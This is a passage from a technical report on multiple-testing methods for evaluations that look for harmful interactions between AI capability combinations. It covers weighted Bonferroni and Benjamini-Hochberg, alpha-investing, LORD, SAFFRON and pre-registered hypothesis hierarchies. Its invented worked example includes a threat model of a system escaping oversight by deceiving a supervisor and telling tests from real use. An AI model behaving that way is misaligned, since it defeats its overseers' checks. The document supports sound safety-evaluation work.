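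The power of weighted Bonferroni is easier to calculate exactly, because its thresholds don't depend on the other results. The next table applies the power formula from *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2009) to the running example, with its binary weights of 7.07 and 0.71. The first column gives the true interaction's size as a multiple of its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

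| True interaction, in standard errors | Power unweighted | Power if flagged | Power if unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5% | 12% | 4% |
| 2.7 | 17% | 33% | 15% |
| 3.7 | 50% | 70% | 47% |
| 5.0 | 91% | 97% | 89% |
| 6.0 | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |

The 10-point interaction with 200 runs per arm corresponds to the row at 2.7. With about 370 runs per arm, it corresponds to the row at 3.7, where an unweighted test has 50% power. A flag raises that power to about 70%, and the lack of a flag lowers it to about 47%.

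The gain is much larger than the loss partly because few pairs are flagged. Multiplying their thresholds by seven within the same budget lowers the threshold for each of the other 415 pairs by only 29%. Power also responds slowly to the threshold, so this cut reduces power by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

However, weighting raises average power only if the threat models flag enough of the real interactions. For interactions in the middle row, they must flag more than about 15%. If they flag a third, as the expert estimates imply, average power rises from 50% to 54%. If the flags are random, it falls to just under 48%. The 20-point gain for a flagged pair therefore overstates the gain for the whole search.

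### Effects of different sizes

Weights make almost no difference in the bottom row of the table. An interaction of six standard errors passes nearly any threshold an evaluator might set, so extra weight on it is wasted. Genovese and colleagues likewise concluded that good weights improve the power of their own procedure except where it is already close to one. For a 5% ceiling and many tests, they calculated that good weights help with effects of up to at least 4.6 standard errors, and they found that the limit is higher in practice.

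Roeder and Wasserman worked out which weights give the highest average power under weighted Bonferroni if the size of every effect is known. A test whose effect is x standard errors should get the weight

w(x) = (m/α) × T(x/2 + c/x)

Here α is the family-wise error rate, T(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and c is a constant that makes the weights average one. When x is very small, c/x is large and the weight is close to zero, because the test would probably miss the effect even with a larger weight. When x is very large, x/2 is large and the weight falls again, so effects of intermediate size get the most weight.

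Suppose 40 of the 435 pairs interact, 20 with a moderate effect of three standard errors and 20 with a large effect of six. The formula gives each pair with a moderate effect a weight of about 20.7 and each pair with a large effect a weight of about 1.1. Compared with dividing the total weight equally among the 40 pairs, this raises the power for moderate effects from 49% to 57% and lowers it for large ones from 99.9% to 99.0%.

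Evaluators don't know the effect sizes in advance, and small changes in them can greatly change the ideal weights. In one of Roeder and Wasserman's examples, 100 of 1,000 tests have an effect of 9.8 standard errors, and the ideal weight for each is 10. If another 100 have an effect of 0.03 instead of zero, the ideal weight for the large effects drops to about 0.01. This hardly matters in practice, since effects that large are detected at either weight.

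Power varies much less than the weights do. Roeder and Wasserman proved that for any fixed ratio between large and small weights, the power gained by flagging a real effect exceeds the power lost by failing to flag one, as long as the flagged share is small enough. Their proof covers an effect that an unweighted test would detect half the time, as in the 50% row above. They also simulated a genetic study with 100,000 tests, 20 of which had real but weak effects, and took the weights from a coarser kind of genetic evidence. Unweighted Bonferroni found two of the 20 effects. Flagging 5% of the tests and giving them ten times the weight of the others found five. The number found ranged from two to six across flagged shares from 1% to 20% and weight ratios up to 50, with no false discoveries.

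A bigger ratio is not always better. In the running example, a ratio of 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1 would raise the middle-row power for a flagged pair from 70% to 79%, but lower it for an unflagged pair from 47% to 34%.

Limits on the weights can prevent the worst outcomes. Dobriban (2016), in *Weighted mining of massive collections of p-values by convex optimization*, points out that a p-value of one in ten billion, divided by a weight of one in a billion, becomes an unremarkable 0.1. A lower limit of 0.5 on the weights would ensure that any p-value below half the unweighted threshold still counts as a discovery, whatever the prior information. In a simulation with 10,000 tests, capping the weights at 2 lost at least half of the achievable power, while a cap of 10 lost little. Lower limits of up to 0.1 also lost little power. The running example's upper weight of 7.07 is under the cap of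 10, and its lower weight of 0.71 is far above 0.1.

The weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has no single best set of weights, because its thresholds depend on how many discoveries it makes. Roquain and van de Wiel (2009), in *Optimal weighting for false discovery rate control*, calculated the best weights for each possible share of rejections, and their procedure switches between these sets accordingly. Larger effects should get the most weight when discoveries are few and the thresholds are strict, but when discoveries are many, larger effects pass anyway and the weight should go to smaller ones. An evaluator searching for rare interactions should plan for strict thresholds, where the best weights are close to Roeder and Wasserman's.

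### Combinations that share arms

The proof above assumes independent tests, but tests of capability combinations share arms. As with the ordinary procedure, the guarantee also holds under positive dependence, meaning that a higher p-value for a true null never makes low p-values elsewhere more likely. *Adapting BH to One- and Two-Way Classified Structures of Hypotheses* (2018) notes that if the original p-values have this property, the weighted ones do too. This is because dividing p-values by fixed positive numbers doesn't change whether they rise or fall.

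For one-sided tests on normally distributed estimates, a simple check is enough. According to Oh (2026), in *Certifying a Sufficient Gaussian Dependence Regime for Learned Weighted FDR Control*, the weighted procedure is valid if no correlation involving a true null is negative. Nobody knows which nulls are true, so in practice the evaluator has to check every correlation. They follow directly from the design if the arms are independent and equally noisy ("none" is the arm with no capabilities):

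| Tests | Shared arms | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AB and AC | none, A | +0.50 |
| AB and CD | none | +0.25 |
| ABC and ABD | none, A, B, AB | +0.50 |
| ABC and AB | none, A, B, AB | −0.71 |
| ABC and DE | none | −0.18 |

The estimates for pairs are positively correlated with each other, as are the estimates for triples. But every pair's estimate is negatively correlated with every triple's, most strongly when the triple contains the pair. This is because the formula for AB adds the rate of harm in the arm with both A and B, while the formula for ABC subtracts it. If harm happens by chance to be more frequent than expected in that arm, AB looks more dangerous and ABC less. The procedure's usual guarantee covers a search of pairs alone, but may fail for a search that mixes pairs and triples.

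Such failures do occur, though those found so far are modest. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, built cases with one-sided tests in which the ordinary procedure, run with a ceiling of 5%, has a false discovery rate arbitrarily close to 8.1%. In those cases the true nulls are positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with the real effects. A search in which most of the pairs are null and the real interactions are triples would have correlations with the same signs, but its false discovery rate wouldn't necessarily rise as far.

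With two-sided tests, which look for a change in either direction, the ordinary procedure can fail to control the false discovery rate even when every correlation is positive. Statisticians had believed for about twenty years that it was safe for correlated two-sided tests on normal data. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a case found by GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% despite a ceiling of 1%. This is a reason to use one-sided tests for harmful interactions and to search separately for capabilities that interfere with each other.

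The standard remedy for arbitrary dependence is the *Benjamini-Yekutieli correction*, published in 2001, which also works with fixed weights. The evaluator divides q by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 435 tests the sum is about 6.65, so a ceiling of 0.05 becomes 0.0075. For the 4,495 pairs and triples together, the sum is about 9.0.

This correction is large, and the danger it protects against is unlikely. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, note that no smaller correction would cover every possible form of dependence, but that the cases known to require the full factor are very unlike normally distributed data. For normal data whose correlations fade with distance along a list, they proved a limit on the false discovery rate that doesn't grow with the number of tests. Capability combinations have no such ordering, so their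 correlations don't fade in this way. For example, AB and CD stay correlated at 0.25 however the evaluator lists them.

Researchers have also found limits on the false discovery rate under negative dependence. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) gives one for the ordinary procedure if the p-values of the true nulls are weakly negatively dependent. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) extends the result to weighted procedures and gives a limit of q × (3.18 + ln(1/q)) for its own procedure. With q = 0.05, the limit is about 6.2 times q, barely better than the correction for 435 tests. It also wouldn't apply to a mixed search of pairs and triples, because some of the true nulls are positively correlated and others negatively.

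Capability testing can use less strict corrections. For example, an evaluator can run the weighted procedure once on the pairs and once on the triples, each with a ceiling of 0.025, which halves the ceiling instead of dividing it by nine. The share of false discoveries in the combined list is never more than the sum of the two separate shares, so the overall rate stays at or below 5%.

If the evaluator expects only a few discoveries, weighted Bonferroni is better still. Its guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests because it comes from adding up their separate error probabilities. With 435 tests, the Benjamini-Yekutieli thresholds don't exceed the Bonferroni ones until there are seven discoveries, more than twice the number of real interactions the expert estimates imply.

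The correlations in the table assume that chance errors in different arms are independent. If all the arms use the same sample of tasks, and the evaluator wants to generalize beyond those tasks, an unlucky sample affects all the arms together and the correlations could have either sign. Oh proposes estimating them from separate reference data. The evaluator uses weighted Benjamini-Hochberg if every estimated correlation is clearly positive, and otherwise uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction with a slightly reduced ceiling. But confirming weak correlations takes a lot of data. Halving the smallest correlation roughly quadruples the number of reference observations needed.

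### Learning the weights from the results

Weights could also come from the test results themselves. If the results showed that pairs involving deception interact more often, an evaluator might want to give all such pairs more weight. Doing this naively breaks the guarantee on the false discovery rate. Ignatiadis and Huber (2017), in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing*, simulated 10,000 true null hypotheses in groups and gave more weight to the groups with more small p-values. The false discovery rate exceeded its 20% limit, and rose further as the number of groups increased. Some groups had more small p-values by luck, and the extra weight made those p-values more likely to count as discoveries.

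Their solution, *independent hypothesis weighting*, prevents a test's own p-value from affecting its weight:

1. Split the tests at random into several groups, or *folds* (five by default).
2. For each fold, use the results of the other folds to learn how some known feature of the tests relates to real effects.
3. Set the weights in the fold from that feature, so that they average one within the fold.
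4. Run the weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on all the tests together.

For capability pairs, the feature could be the number of threat models that include a pair, or the experts' score for it. The test results would then determine how much the threat models should affect the weights. For an exact guarantee, the evaluator also picks a cutoff and hides the exact value of every p-value below it from the learning step. P-values above the cutoff can influence the weights but can't become discoveries. Without these restrictions, tests in different folds could raise each other's chances of rejection.

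This method is poorly suited to capability pairs. The folds must be independent, but all the pair tests share at least one arm. The evaluator could give each of the five folds its own no-capability arm and 30 single-capability arms, which would take 590 arms instead of 466, or about 27% more runs. Even then, a search with only three real interactions would give the method very little to learn from. By contrast, Ignatiadis and Huber's main example is a genetics dataset with almost 16 billion tests.

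Setting aside some runs to learn the weights is not a good alternative either. Roeder and Wasserman report earlier findings that this has no more power than an unweighted test on all the runs. Weights for capability combinations will therefore have to come from outside the evaluation.

### Padding the list with certain discoveries

Because the thresholds loosen with each discovery, an evaluator could deliberately loosen them by including combinations that are sure to count as discoveries. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, quote an early version of this objection from Finner and Roters (2001), in which a researcher who cares about one hypothesis adds another that is almost certain to be rejected. If the first hypothesis is then rejected by mistake, that is only one of two discoveries, so the researcher can test it at twice the intended error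 rate without exceeding the limit on false discoveries.

The effect can be much larger in a long search. Suppose an evaluator adds 20 pairs with well-known, very strong interactions to the 435 pairs under study, without using weights. The known pairs would be the first 20 discoveries, so a new pair would only have to meet the threshold for the 21st, which is 21 × 0.05/455, or about 0.0023. That is about 20 times the threshold for a first discovery in the original search. If none of the 435 pairs interacts, about one of them will pass at this threshold by chance. The report would then list about 21 discoveries, of which roughly 5% are false, consistent with the procedure's guarantee, but the only new discovery would be the false one.

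With weights, padding the list uses less of the budget, because interactions that strong pass even with a low weight, leaving more for the others. An evaluator may pad the list without meaning to, for instance by including old findings to check that the test setup works.

The simplest defence is to decide in advance which tests count and to leave out combinations whose interaction is already known. Those can be listed separately and used to check the setup. Another option is to combine the weights with the importance weights from Benjamini and Hochberg's 1997 paper. *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control* (2008) proves a guarantee for procedures that use both kinds. The thresholds in these procedures loosen with the total importance of the discoveries, not with their number, so known interactions with an importance near zero would hardly affect the other tests. Weighted Bonferroni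 avoids the problem entirely, since no result changes another test's threshold.

These defences limit the padding, but a reader may still want to know how far to trust a particular finding. Barber and Samworth point to the *local false discovery rate*, which is the probability that a given discovery is false given its own evidence. Suppose that real interactions in the running example always have an effect of 2.7 standard errors, and that the experts' estimates of 5% and 0.5% are right. A p-value of 0.00135 would pass the padded threshold for either kind of pair, but the probability that the discovery is false would be about 18% for a flagged pair and about 70% for an unflagged pair. Adding known interactions to the list changes neither figure, though both are only as accurate as the experts' estimates and the assumed effect size.

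## Alpha-investing: testing the most plausible combinations first

The weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, so it doesn't suit an evaluator who tests combinations one at a time and has to report each result before starting the next test. *Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) provides a rule for this situation. The evaluator starts with a small error budget, the *alpha-wealth*, and stakes part of it on each test. If the test rejects its null hypothesis, the evaluator earns a fixed reward; otherwise, the evaluator loses the stake. Threat models can set the order, so that the most plausible combinations are tested while there is still wealth to stake.

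With a 5% limit on false discoveries, the rule works like this:

1. Start with alpha-wealth of 0.0475, which is 0.05 × 0.95.
2. Choose the next combination and a threshold a, such that a/(1 − a) is no more than the current wealth.
3. Run the test. If the p-value is above a, subtract a/(1 − a) from the wealth.
4. If the p-value is at or below a, report a discovery and add 0.05 to the wealth.
5. Return to step 2, or stop.

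The evaluator may use earlier test results to choose the next combination and its threshold, but must choose both before seeing the data for that test.

Suppose the evaluator always stakes half the current wealth. The first stake is 0.02375, which gives a threshold of about 0.023. The table shows what happens if every test fails.

| Test | Wealth before | Threshold | Wealth after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
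| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.0232 | 0.0238 |
| 2 | 0.0238 | 0.0117 | 0.0119 |
| 3 | 0.0119 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0059 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 6 | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

If the first test succeeds instead, the wealth rises to 0.0975 and the second test has a threshold of about 0.046.

In an example with seven pairs, two interact and have p-values of 0.01 and 0.02, while the other five have p-values above 0.3. If the threat models rank the two real interactions first, both are detected, and the evaluator has wealth of 0.0046 left after the other five tests fail. If the threat models rank them last, the sixth test has a threshold of 0.0007, so both are missed and the wealth ends below 0.0004. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a 5% ceiling would detect neither, whatever the order.

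### The marginal false discovery rate

Foster and Stine's rule limits the *marginal false discovery rate* (mFDR), which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. The ordinary false discovery rate is the expected value of the ratio of false discoveries to all discoveries. The version of the mFDR used here adds 0.95 to the denominator.

The proof explains the odd-looking price of a/(1 − a). Imagine a running balance equal to

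0.05 × (discoveries) + 0.0475 − (false discoveries) − (wealth)

The balance starts at zero. Suppose the evaluator tests a true null hypothesis at threshold a. With probability a, the test produces a false discovery and the balance falls by 1, because the two amounts of 0.05 cancel. With probability 1 − a, the test fails, the wealth drops by a/(1 − a), and the balance rises by the same amount. The average change is −a + a = 0. If the interaction is real, a discovery leaves the balance unchanged and a failure raises it, so the balance never falls on average. Since the wealth can't go below zero, the expected number of false discoveries is at most 0.05 × (expected discoveries + 0.95), which is the 5% limit on the mFDR. If no combination interacts, the whole search produces at most 0.05 false discoveries on average.

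The mFDR and the false discovery rate can be far apart. For example, if nine of ten repetitions of an evaluation each produce a single false discovery and the tenth produces 100 real ones, the average share of false discoveries is 90%, but only 9 of the 109 discoveries, about 8%, are false. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2017) simulated a less extreme case with 3,000 tests and 300 real effects whose measurement errors had a correlation of 0.9. A fixed cutoff of three standard errors kept the mFDR below 20%, while the false discovery rate was above 60%. Because the errors moved together, the real effects tended to be detected or missed together, and when they were missed, most of the discoveries were false. Real effects in capability pairs that share arms also tend to be detected or missed together, though their correlations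 are only 0.25 or 0.5.

Foster and Stine acknowledge that the mFDR is the weaker criterion. They partly make up for this by proving that their limit holds at every discovery, so an evaluator can stop testing right after a discovery without exceeding the limit.

### How much the order matters

Halving the wealth each time uses it up too quickly for a long queue. Foster and Stine also suggested a slower schedule. The evaluator stakes half the wealth on the first test, a third of what is left on the second, a quarter of what is left on the third, and so on, restarting the sequence after each discovery. The next table applies both schedules to the running example of 435 pairs, assuming no discoveries so far. Power is calculated for an interaction of 10 percentage points with 200 runs per arm.

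| Place in the queue | Threshold, halving | Power | Threshold, slower schedule | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.023 | 77% | 0.023 | 77% |
| 2nd | 0.012 | 68% | 0.0079 | 62% |
| 6th | 0.00074 | 32% | 0.0011 | 37% |
| 10th | 0.000046 | 12% | 0.00043 | 27% |
| 20th | 0.000000045 | 0.4% | 0.00011 | 17% |
| 100th | almost zero | almost zero | 0.0000047 | 4% |
| 435th | almost zero | almost zero | 0.00000025 | 1% |

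Testing the 20 flagged pairs first gives them an average power of about 32% under the slower schedule, almost the same as the 33% that each has under weighted Bonferroni. The other 415 pairs average about 3%, compared with 15% under weighted Bonferroni. Alpha-investing therefore has an advantage only if an early discovery refills the wealth or if experts can rank the flagged pairs. Ranking matters because a flagged pair's power depends heavily on whether it is tested 1st or 20th.

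Javanmard and Montanari measured how much a good testing order helps in a simulation with 3,000 hypotheses. They gave each hypothesis two independent noisy measurements, using one to set the order and the other for the test. When real effects were rare, ordering raised the power of their rule by as much as 20%, or 30% when the ordering measurement had half the noise variance of the test data. With the noisier ordering, their rule beat an improved version of Benjamini-Hochberg when at most about 15% of the effects were real. These results are encouraging, but even the noisier ordering measurement was as accurate as the test itself, and a threat model is unlikely to predict interactions that well.

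### Rules that limit the ordinary false discovery rate

Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, let the evaluator set the amount of alpha-wealth deducted for a test separately from the test's threshold and reward. The deduction applies whether or not the test succeeds. A formula caps the reward, and the cap is higher for tests with little chance of detecting even the largest plausible effect. For example, a test with a deduction of 0.01 can earn at most 0.06 if the largest plausible effect would be certain to pass, but 0.07 if it would pass only half the time. Aharoni and Rosset used this freedom to find the combination of threshold and reward with the highest expected reward. Their guarantee still covered only the mFDR.

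Javanmard and Montanari proved that such rules also limit the ordinary false discovery rate if the p-values of the true nulls are independent of each other and of the other p-values, and if an extra discovery never lowers a later threshold. The halving rule meets the second condition. The limit in their theorem is the starting wealth plus the reward, which is 9.75% in the example above. To lower this limit to 5%, the evaluator could start with 0.005 and earn 0.045 per discovery, as Javanmard and Montanari did in their simulations.

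They also proposed *LORD*, short for "levels based on recent discovery". Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, improved it to LORD++. The evaluator spreads the starting wealth W over all future tests in instalments that never increase. Each discovery brings new wealth, which the evaluator spreads over the tests that follow it in the same way. If g(k) is the share in the kth instalment, and the discoveries so far came at tests t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the threshold for test t is

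W × g(t) + (0.05 − W) × g(t − t₁) + 0.05 × [g(t − t₂) + g(t − t₃) + …]

The thresholds used so far then never add up to more than 0.05 times the number of discoveries, or 0.05 if there are none. The first discovery adds less to the amount available for later thresholds than other discoveries do, because the denominator of the false discovery rate is one whether there have been zero discoveries or one.

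An evaluator can use the binary weights from the running example in this schedule by giving each of the first 20 places a share of 0.0163 and each of the other 415 a share of 0.0016. If W is 0.05, the thresholds equal those of weighted Bonferroni until the second discovery and are higher after that. This gives the evaluator more power, but the procedure no longer limits the chance of even one false discovery, and it requires independent tests.

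Capability pairs that share arms violate this independence requirement, sometimes seriously. Suppose neither AB nor AC interacts, but AB is tested first under the halving rule and passes by chance, which sets AC's threshold at 0.046. Their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, so the random error that made AB pass probably raised AC's estimate too. AC then has about a 28% chance of passing, rather than 4.6%. This violates a condition of even the mFDR limit, that each true null must pass with a probability no higher than its threshold, given the earlier outcomes. Weighted Benjamini-Hochberg remains valid under positive correlations of this kind.

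The evaluator could use fresh runs for every test, but 435 pairs would then take 1,740 arms instead of 466. Alternatively, the evaluator could use Javanmard and Montanari's version of LORD, which works under any dependence between tests, but it would make each of 435 equal thresholds about six times stricter.

### Charging less for some tests

LORD charges the evaluator for every test, including tests of real interactions, which can't produce false discoveries. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, proposed a rule that estimates how much of the budget has gone to true nulls. With the default setting, a test with a p-value of 0.5 or lower is free, and any other test costs twice its threshold. A true null with evenly spread p-values lands on each side half the time, so its average cost is still equal to its threshold. A real interaction rarely has a p-value above 0.5 and costs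 almost nothing. (If the dividing line is the test's own threshold a instead of 0.5, a failed test costs a/(1 − a), which is Foster and Stine's price.)

SAFFRON wastes error budget on negative interactions. A one-sided test for harm tends to give them p-values close to 1, and SAFFRON deducts twice the test's threshold for each. *ADDIS* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) solves this by ignoring every test with a p-value above 0.5. It also deducts nothing for p-values of 0.25 or lower, and four times the threshold for those in between. The next table gives the average deduction per test as a multiple of its threshold, for normally distributed estimates.

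| True interaction | LORD | SAFFRON | ADDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One standard error below zero | 1 | 1.68 | 0.45 |
| 2.7 standard errors above zero | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

In Tian and Ramdas's simulations, ADDIS had more power than both other rules when the true nulls were one standard error below zero, and lost almost no power when they were exactly zero. Both newer rules are guaranteed to limit the ordinary false discovery rate only if the tests are independent.

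The running example has only about three real interactions among 435 pairs, so SAFFRON's discount on real effects would save little. ADDIS looks more promising because overlapping hazards and ceilings produced negative interactions in the studies by Lia and Dipta and in *ClawsBench*.

### Running out of wealth, and having too much

A long run of tests that find nothing leaves the evaluator with so little wealth that only an extremely strong interaction could pass. Ramdas and colleagues call this *alpha-death*. When they simulated a stream of tests in which 1% of the effects were real, the wealth fell to almost nothing and the discoveries stopped for the rest of the experiment.

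This is hard to avoid with the expert estimates in the running example. If a flagged pair has a 5% chance of interacting, the break-even threshold, at which wealth stays level on average, is about 0.0009, and power there is about 35%. For an unflagged pair with a 0.5% chance, the break-even threshold is about 0.00002 and power is about 9%. At higher thresholds the evaluator loses wealth on average, although a lucky discovery may still come in time.

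The opposite failure, *piggybacking*, happens after a run of discoveries. With the halving rule, three discoveries in a row raise the wealth to 0.1975 and the next threshold to 9%. After ten in a row, the next threshold is about 21%. As with a padded list in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the overall limit still holds, but the later discoveries deserve much less trust. An evaluator could cause this deliberately by testing obvious interactions first, or accidentally through a lucky order.

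Ramdas and colleagues demonstrated piggybacking with 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which few were. The share of false discoveries jumped after the change. Their remedy is a *decaying memory*, in which each discovery counts for 1% less with every further test. This smoothed out most of the jump with little loss of power. For alpha-death, they suggest pausing until the old discoveries have faded, then restarting with fresh wealth. Both remedies replace the limit on false discoveries over the whole search with one that mainly covers recent discoveries.

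Even without such runs, the share of false discoveries in a single search can be well above its average. In another simulation by Javanmard and Montanari, with 1,000 tests and the 100 real effects tested first, alpha-investing kept the false discovery rate below 5%, but in 13% of repetitions more than 15% of the discoveries were false. They designed a version of LORD that stops testing once the stakes lost on failed tests approach a fixed limit. In simulations with 5 to 40 real effects tested first, the share of false discoveries reached 15% in at most 2.8% of repetitions, and this version still found about two thirds of the real effects.

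### Paying for data as well as errors

An evaluator can run out of test runs as well as alpha-wealth. With 200 runs per arm, a four-arm test on fresh data takes 800 runs. *Cost-Aware Generalized α-Investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Cook, Dubey and Lee, 2024) adds a second budget for data. Before each test, the method uses the prior probability that the null hypothesis is true to choose four things together: the significance threshold, the alpha-wealth spent on the test, the alpha-wealth gained if the test rejects the null, and the number of samples. It sets the amount spent so that alpha-wealth stays constant on average, which protects against both alpha-death and piggybacking. In the paper's experiments, no single test could use more than 2.5% of the alpha-wealth.

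They compared the method with older rules on simulated data, using up to 1,000 tests and a total budget of 1,000 samples. About 10% of the effects were real. The table gives averages over 10,000 repetitions.

| Rule | Samples per test | Tests run | Real effects found | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-investing, staking a tenth of the wealth | 1 | 82 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| SAFFRON | 1 | 1,000 | 1.28 | 0.07 |
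| LORD++ | 1 | 1,000 | 2.06 | 0.07 |
| Cost-aware | 1 | 953 | 4.23 | 0.12 |
| Cost-aware | chosen for each test | 226 | 19.11 | 0.22 |
| LORD++ | 3 | 334 | 22.54 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from taking more samples per test. LORD++ with three samples per test found more real effects than the cost-aware method, though it also made more false discoveries. Cook and colleagues point out that they picked three after trying every number from one to ten, which a real investigator couldn't do. But an evaluator who has a reasonable idea of how many runs an interaction needs may do about as well with a simpler rule.

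Cook and colleagues also used two gene-expression datasets. In the first, they looked for genes that were more active in prostate tumours, with a budget of 1,000 samples. An older rule that used 50 samples per gene ran out of data after 20 genes. With three samples per gene, the same rule tested many more genes but missed nearly all of the first 50, including many with clear differences. The cost-aware method used 15.5 samples per gene on average. In the second dataset, with a budget of 100,000 samples, it tested 797 genes and made about 177 discoveries. The older rule, using 1,120 samples per gene, tested 90 genes and made 32 discoveries. Nobody knows which of these discoveries are real, so the experiment shows how many tests and discoveries each method got from its budget, but not how accurate the discoveries were.

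Random errors in the prior probabilities did little harm, but consistently overestimating the chance of a real effect made the method use up its alpha-wealth too fast. When 90% of the null hypotheses were true and the method assumed 85%, it ran 273 fewer tests. Experts who overrate their own threat models would cause the same problem.

### Stopping each test early

Evaluators often look at results while runs are still coming in. With an ordinary p-value, stopping as soon as the result looks significant raises the rate of false discoveries, because each look is another chance for a false positive. An *always-valid* p-value avoids this. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value ever falls to or below a threshold *a* is at most *a*, however often the evaluator checks.

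*Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (Yao, Sun and Gang, 2025) combines always-valid p-values with alpha-investing. Several tests can run at once, and new ones can start at any time. At each decision point, the investigator can declare a result, continue collecting data, or drop the test. A discovery in one test immediately provides wealth for the other running tests. Earlier rules for overlapping tests generally fixed each test's threshold when it started.

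Always-valid tests would suit capability testing well because interactions vary so much in size. The average interaction in the skill-pairing study by Xie and colleagues was 32 percentage points, which would be almost five standard errors with only 50 independent runs per arm. An evaluator who saw an interaction that large could stop the test early and use the remaining runs on pairs with unclear results. However, an always-valid test requires stronger evidence than an ordinary test with the same fixed number of runs.

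Yao and colleagues designed their main version for product experiments that compare two options, such as two web page designs. It limits the *false selection rate*, the expected share of declared winners that are the worse option. They proved that the limit holds at every decision point and report higher power than existing methods on simulated and real data. But this version assumes that one option is always better. A pair of capabilities may not interact at all, so an evaluator would need the variant for ordinary null hypotheses, which they cover only briefly. Their method builds on e-values, another measure of evidence, as do the versions of LORD and SAFFRON in *e-GAI* (2025).

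### When new models and combinations keep arriving

Discoveries under alpha-investing are final, but the weighted Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works on a fixed list, and rerunning it on a longer list can undo earlier discoveries. Suppose that one of the 435 pairs has a p-value of 0.0001 and no other pair comes close to passing. Without weights, that pair passes the first threshold of 0.000115. If the next version of the system has three more capabilities, there are 528 pairs and the first threshold falls to 0.000095. Rerunning the procedure would then withdraw the discovery, even though the evidence for that pair is the same. This would be awkward if the developer had already delayed a release because of it.

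Failures are usually final too. Unlike in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a discovery helps only later tests (or, in the rules by Yao and colleagues, those still running), so a pair that narrowly fails early stays undiscovered even if ten discoveries follow.

Weights are also harder to use in a stream of tests. Nobody knows how many combinations will arrive, so the evaluator can't scale the weights to average one. Ramdas and colleagues allow weights in their rules, but the reward for a discovery shrinks as the weight grows. To use a weight of 7, the evaluator has to spend about seven times the usual wealth on the test or lose wealth even after a discovery. In one of their simulations, giving real effects a weight below one produced more discoveries than a weight above one, because most of those effects were strong enough to be detected anyway and the lower weights earned larger rewards.

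A single stream lets evaluators use results from one model to order the tests on the next, so a pair that interacted in the last model can be tested first in the new one. But the stream can also use up most of its alpha-wealth before evaluators reach the model that matters most. Suppose an evaluator tests the 20 flagged pairs on each of nine models, using the slower schedule, and finds nothing in the first eight. The first test on the ninth model would then have about 3% power, compared with 77% for the first test on the first model.

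Giving each model fresh wealth would restore that power, but false alarms would add up across models. If no pair interacted in any of the nine models, the chance of at least one false discovery could reach about 37%, compared with 5% for a single stream. Evaluators have little reason to test in sequence when all of a model's results are available before the release decision. They can instead use weighted Benjamini-Hochberg to test each model's pairs as one batch, and its guarantee covers pairs that share arms. Alpha-investing is more useful when an evaluator has to act on each result as it comes in and can do fresh runs for every test.

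## Hierarchies of hypotheses registered in advance

Under alpha-investing, the evaluator can choose each test after seeing the earlier results. In a *hypothesis hierarchy*, the evaluator decides before testing begins which tests will go ahead only if others succeed. Outsiders can then check whether the evaluator kept to the plan, and the evaluator skips combinations whose prerequisite tests did not succeed.

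The examples below use an invented evaluation with two threat models. In one, an attacker steals data from a company network using phishing, lateral movement and log tampering (erasing the traces of an intrusion). In the other, a system escapes oversight because it can deceive a supervisor and also tell a test from real use. The evaluator sets up five null hypotheses:

- *data-theft family*: no combination of the three attack capabilities has a harmful interaction
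- *phishing pair*: phishing and lateral movement have none
- *tampering pair*: lateral movement and log tampering have none
- *triple*: the three attack capabilities have no harmful three-way interaction
- *oversight pair*: deception and test recognition have none

To test the family, the evaluator compares a system that has all three attack capabilities with the sum of their separate effects:

p111 − p100 − p010 − p001 + 2 × p000

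This takes five arms, while testing every pair and the triple takes eight. If the family test fails, the evaluator saves three arms, or 600 runs at 200 per arm.

The family contrast is the sum of the three pair interactions and the three-way interaction, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. If the interaction is +10 points for phishing with lateral movement and −10 for log tampering with lateral movement, and the other interactions are zero, the contrast is zero and the gate will probably stay closed.

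### Fixed sequences and gates

The simplest hierarchy is a *fixed sequence*. The evaluator ranks the hypotheses, tests each in order at the full 0.05 significance level, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. No correction for multiple testing is needed, because a false discovery can happen only if the first true null hypothesis in the sequence is rejected, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

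Drug trials often use this method. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) illustrates the method's main drawback with a trial whose first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and whose second has 0.001. Because the first result isn't significant, the second can't count as significant either, although a Bonferroni correction would have accepted it.

A fixed sequence suits a short list of tests that are each likely to succeed, so it is a poor fit for the 20 flagged pairs in the running example. If each pair has a 5% chance of interacting, and each test has 86% power at the 0.05 level, the first test will be significant only about 9% of the time, and the other 91% of evaluations will end there.

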